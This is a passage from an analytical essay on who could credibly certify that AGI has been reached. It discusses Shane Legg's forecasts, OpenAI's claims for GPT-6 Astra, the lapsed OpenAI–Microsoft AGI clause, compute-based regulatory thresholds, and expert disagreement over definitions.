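He also kept to his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He had given the same figure in December 2025, when he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Keeping that figure implies that he had become a little more optimistic. If minimal AGI were equally likely to arrive in each remaining month, nine months without it should have lowered his estimate to between 35 and 40 per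 cent, depending on whether "by 2028" means the start or end of that year.

Legg's own organisation uses more than one standard for AGI. He is a director of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched that month to publish essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That sounds more like Legg's full AGI than his minimal AGI. If his forecast comes true, he could announce minimal AGI while the institute still says that AGI has not arrived.

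Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, gave the most testable response. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Legg's challenge stage is designed to find such things. Nobody appears to have put Astra through it, so Brockman and Walsh were both predicting what it would find.

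### Comparing Astra with every test at once

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, tried to supply the missing evidence without choosing a definition. On 10 September it published a comparison of Astra's public results with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed over the years. The society did not run its own tests of the model.

Astra's scores varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These percentages can't be compared because the tests differ in difficulty. Without human results, they also don't show whether Astra is above or below a typical person on any of the tests.

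Many of the proposed tests had no direct result. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society's table lists only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from OpenAI's earlier models. The Lovelace Test assesses whether a system can originate something that its designers can't explain by its design. The society also covers research on robots and self-driving cars, and proposals that need much more than a chat interface, such as Wozniak's coffee test, the Robot Student Test and Nilsson's employment test.

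Evidence from an earlier model is weak evidence about a later one. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, GPT-5 won a smaller share of its games than GPT-4.5 had, though its games were longer. The society itself warns against crediting one system with the abilities of several, and that warning applies here. But the society marks these entries, so a careful reader won't mistake them for results.

The comparison usefully lists what people had and hadn't tested, but the society can't use it to reach a verdict because it has no rule for combining the rows. A certifier can't count a missing result as either a failure or a pass. Even if Astra filled every row, people could still disagree about which rows mattered.

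### Six possible arbiters

A company, a panel, a benchmark organisation, a forecasting site, a society or a government could each issue the verdict. The table compares them.

| Arbiter | What it knows | What it stands to gain | Whom its verdict binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the harness and any failures it has kept private | Sales, investment and prestige | Nobody, unless a contract refers to it |
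| Panel set up by a contract | Whatever the parties show it | Fees, and perhaps further appointments | The parties |
| Benchmark organisation | Its own test in great detail | Attention, and demand for its next test | Nobody |
| Forecasting site's administrators | Published evidence | Little from either answer | People who forecast on the question |
| Scholarly society | The history of the definitions and tests | Standing for its field and its members' theories | Nobody |
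| Government evaluator | As much as the developer, if the law gives it access | Success for a national industry, or grounds for regulating one | Everyone the law covers |

The developer knows the most about its system, but it also has the clearest reason to say that the system is AGI, and it chooses which results to publish. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the company has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI's launch materials for Astra left GDPval out. The omission may have an innocent explanation, but the GDPval score was the result most needed to check Brockman's claim against the charter.

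A benchmark organisation, by contrast, might be slow to declare that AGI has been reached, because its work is to find things that machines can't do and it would have less to do afterwards. In this case, ARC Prize's caution seems to have been right. Brockman announced that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", while ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Walsh agreed that the benchmark measures only one part of general intelligence.

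Administrators of a forecasting site are probably the least biased of the six, and they apply criteria written years in advance. But they can only rule on events that happen. For example, Barnett's Metaculus question requires a system to assemble a model Ferrari. If no company demonstrates this, the administrators have nothing to rule on, even if several systems could do it.

A government evaluator could have both the access and the authority, but in practice it often has neither in time. The Next Web (2026) reports that reviews before release are voluntary in the US, and that the EU's powers to evaluate a model start only once it is on the market. TechRadar, discussing proposals by Demis Hassabis, observes that a watchdog must be independent enough to challenge the companies that fund it, and must have legitimacy outside America. A compulsory levy would help with independence, since a company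 couldn't withdraw its money after an unwelcome ruling, but a Chinese developer would still have little reason to accept an American finding.

No candidate combines full knowledge, impartiality and authority, so dividing the work would be sensible. The developer could supply the system and its records, outside challengers could search for failures, and an arbiter that neither side chose alone could rule on any they reported. OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to a somewhat similar arrangement.

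### A panel with money at stake

When its partnership with Microsoft began in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so somebody would eventually have to decide when AGI had been reached. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the later versions of the partnership's AGI clause.

According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive. This threshold is 100,000 times the one in Fry's million-dollar test, and it is likewise both too hard and too easy. Accountants could have settled most of the question, which was an advantage, but they would still have had to judge how much a system could earn before it had earned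 it.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would have had large consequences:

- OpenAI would have stopped sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted through 2030.

Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service also lasted only until AGI. Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

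OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to want the panel to confirm that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft had a strong reason to want it to disagree. That conflict is a good reason to appoint an outsider. OpenAI also controlled the timing, because the panel would act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI.

The announcement left out who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, what evidence they would see and how they would vote. It also didn't define AGI. In February 2026 the two companies said that their "contractual definition of AGI" remained the same, so they had one, but they didn't give it in that statement either.

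The definition matters more than the number of experts. If experts are answering the same question, each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 94 per cent. But experts on AGI often disagree because they are answering different questions. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models, and Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who think it hasn't come yet. Without a fixed definition, whoever appointed the panel would have decided the result, because a panel with two members who shared Agüera y Arcas's view and one who disagreed would have verified AGI, and a panel with the opposite balance would have refused.

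The arrangement lasted six months. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but lost its exclusivity. The announcement didn't mention the panel, which appears never to have ruled on anything. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and Brockman's answer to reporters in September confirms it.

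Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the new deal and Brockman's welcome to the AGI era, and suggests that money explains OpenAI's changes of position. The timing is striking, but not all of the incentives fit that explanation. A successful declaration under the old terms would have saved OpenAI a great deal of money, so the new deal removed its main financial reason to make one. The deal also removed the check on such a declaration, so by September Brockman could say that AGI had arrived without giving anyone a reason to demand proof.

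### Laws that avoid the word

The EU and California have also regulated powerful models without defining AGI or requiring regulators to decide whether a model qualifies. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26.

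The amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. But a developer can calculate it before training begins, and two honest people will get nearly the same number. A legal duty triggered by AGI would take effect only after an argument about whether AGI had been reached, and companies that wanted to avoid the duty would have every reason to prolong that argument.

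### The case for a yes or no

Some uses do need a dated verdict. For example, Legg's forecast of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 can't be assessed unless someone decides whether it arrived by then. Bets on AGI and contracts whose payments depend on it need a verdict too. A government that planned to support people who lost their jobs to general systems might also reasonably want one.

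But these users need different levels of certainty. In the earlier illustration, a system still had a 17 per cent chance of a disqualifying gap after one good search had found none. A firm that planned to replace all its staff with the system would be foolish to accept that risk. A government that wanted safety rules in place before AGI arrived should have acted long before that search, because wrongly failing a system is worse for its purpose than wrongly passing one. A single certificate would have to use the same pass mark for both.

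A certificate would also hide how uneven a system's abilities are. Suppose that Osprey fails only at learning card games and another system fails at everything that involves understanding people. Neither gets the certificate, though a call centre could safely use Osprey and should avoid the other system. Its manager could see this difference in a cognitive profile, but not in the certification results.

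Definitions of AGI matter most when a system is close to it. All of them exclude a pocket calculator and would include a machine that was better than everyone at everything, but between those extremes they put the arrival of AGI at different dates. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said in 2023 that it had already arrived. If Legg's median forecast is right, minimal AGI will come around 2028 and full AGI between about 2031 and 2034. The date of AGI could therefore fall anywhere within about a decade, and people would start asking for it when the definitions disagreed most.

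The companies with the most money at stake in a verdict seem to have reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI and Microsoft had a definition and an agreed process, but replaced both with two dates, 2030 and 2032, and a cap. Microsoft said the change was meant to provide flexibility and certainty. Investors don't seem to be waiting for a verdict either. The Fortune headline of Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, adds that the market doesn't care.

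The dispute over whether AGI is already here suggests that better evidence would only partly bring the experts into agreement.

### Whether it has already happened

Early in 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in Nature that AI already has human-level intelligence, partly because of its success in Turing tests. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this redefines AGI. They say that researchers originally used the term for systems that cope flexibly and reliably with unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on well-known tests don't establish that ability.

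They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they have never seen before, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, and their final classifications often agreed. When the evidence was mixed, though, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

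The pigeons are a good reason not to infer general ability from one kind of test. They are a weaker objection to Legg's procedure, because a challenger would soon find something else that people can do and pigeons can't. The news experiment would help such a challenger. Overconfidence is a difference in behaviour, so she could test for it without a theory of how the system or people work internally. She could ask the system and fifty adults how sure they were about a set of doubtful sources, then compare their answers with the facts.

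Other parts of the reply are less convincing. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but productivity gains depend on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also play down AI solutions to open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques. Even if they are right, this doesn't count against minimal AGI, because hardly anyone can solve such problems by any method.

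The researchers Musser interviewed disagree more about what to call the machines' abilities than about what the machines can do. Like Morris and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability, and he thinks the first language models were general, though barely articulate. He argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. (People are different, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still play chess or compose music.) But attempting a task is a much lower standard than doing it as well as a typical person.

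Bach objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. This is a standard for how a system learns, and a system could fail it while passing every task in Legg's procedure. Goertzel says that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Being limited to what Goertzel can do wouldn't rule out minimal AGI, since a machine that could do everything he can would easily qualify. Lacking a creative spark might rule it out, if a challenger could devise a task that tests for one and that most adults pass.

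A test could settle some of this, such as whether Astra is more overconfident than people, but not whether the definition should include learning from less text. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, similarly argues in Information Age that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter contains a value judgement no benchmark can check, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

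People may come to agree that AGI has been reached before any arbiter rules on it. Brockman suggested that people would look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about the time of Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". If people do come to call such systems AGI, the term will have a somewhat settled meaning, but the companies that use it most will have had a large part in choosing that meaning. Common usage also can't give forecasters an exact date, and it wouldn't show whether Osprey can learn a card game.

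Someone who needs a verdict would therefore do better to ask for a narrower one. An arbiter could certify that a particular version of Osprey, in a stated harness, met Legg's standard for minimal AGI on a given date. The certificate would also state the size of the search that had found no admissible failure. Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Goertzel could all accept that statement and still disagree about whether to call the machine an AGI.
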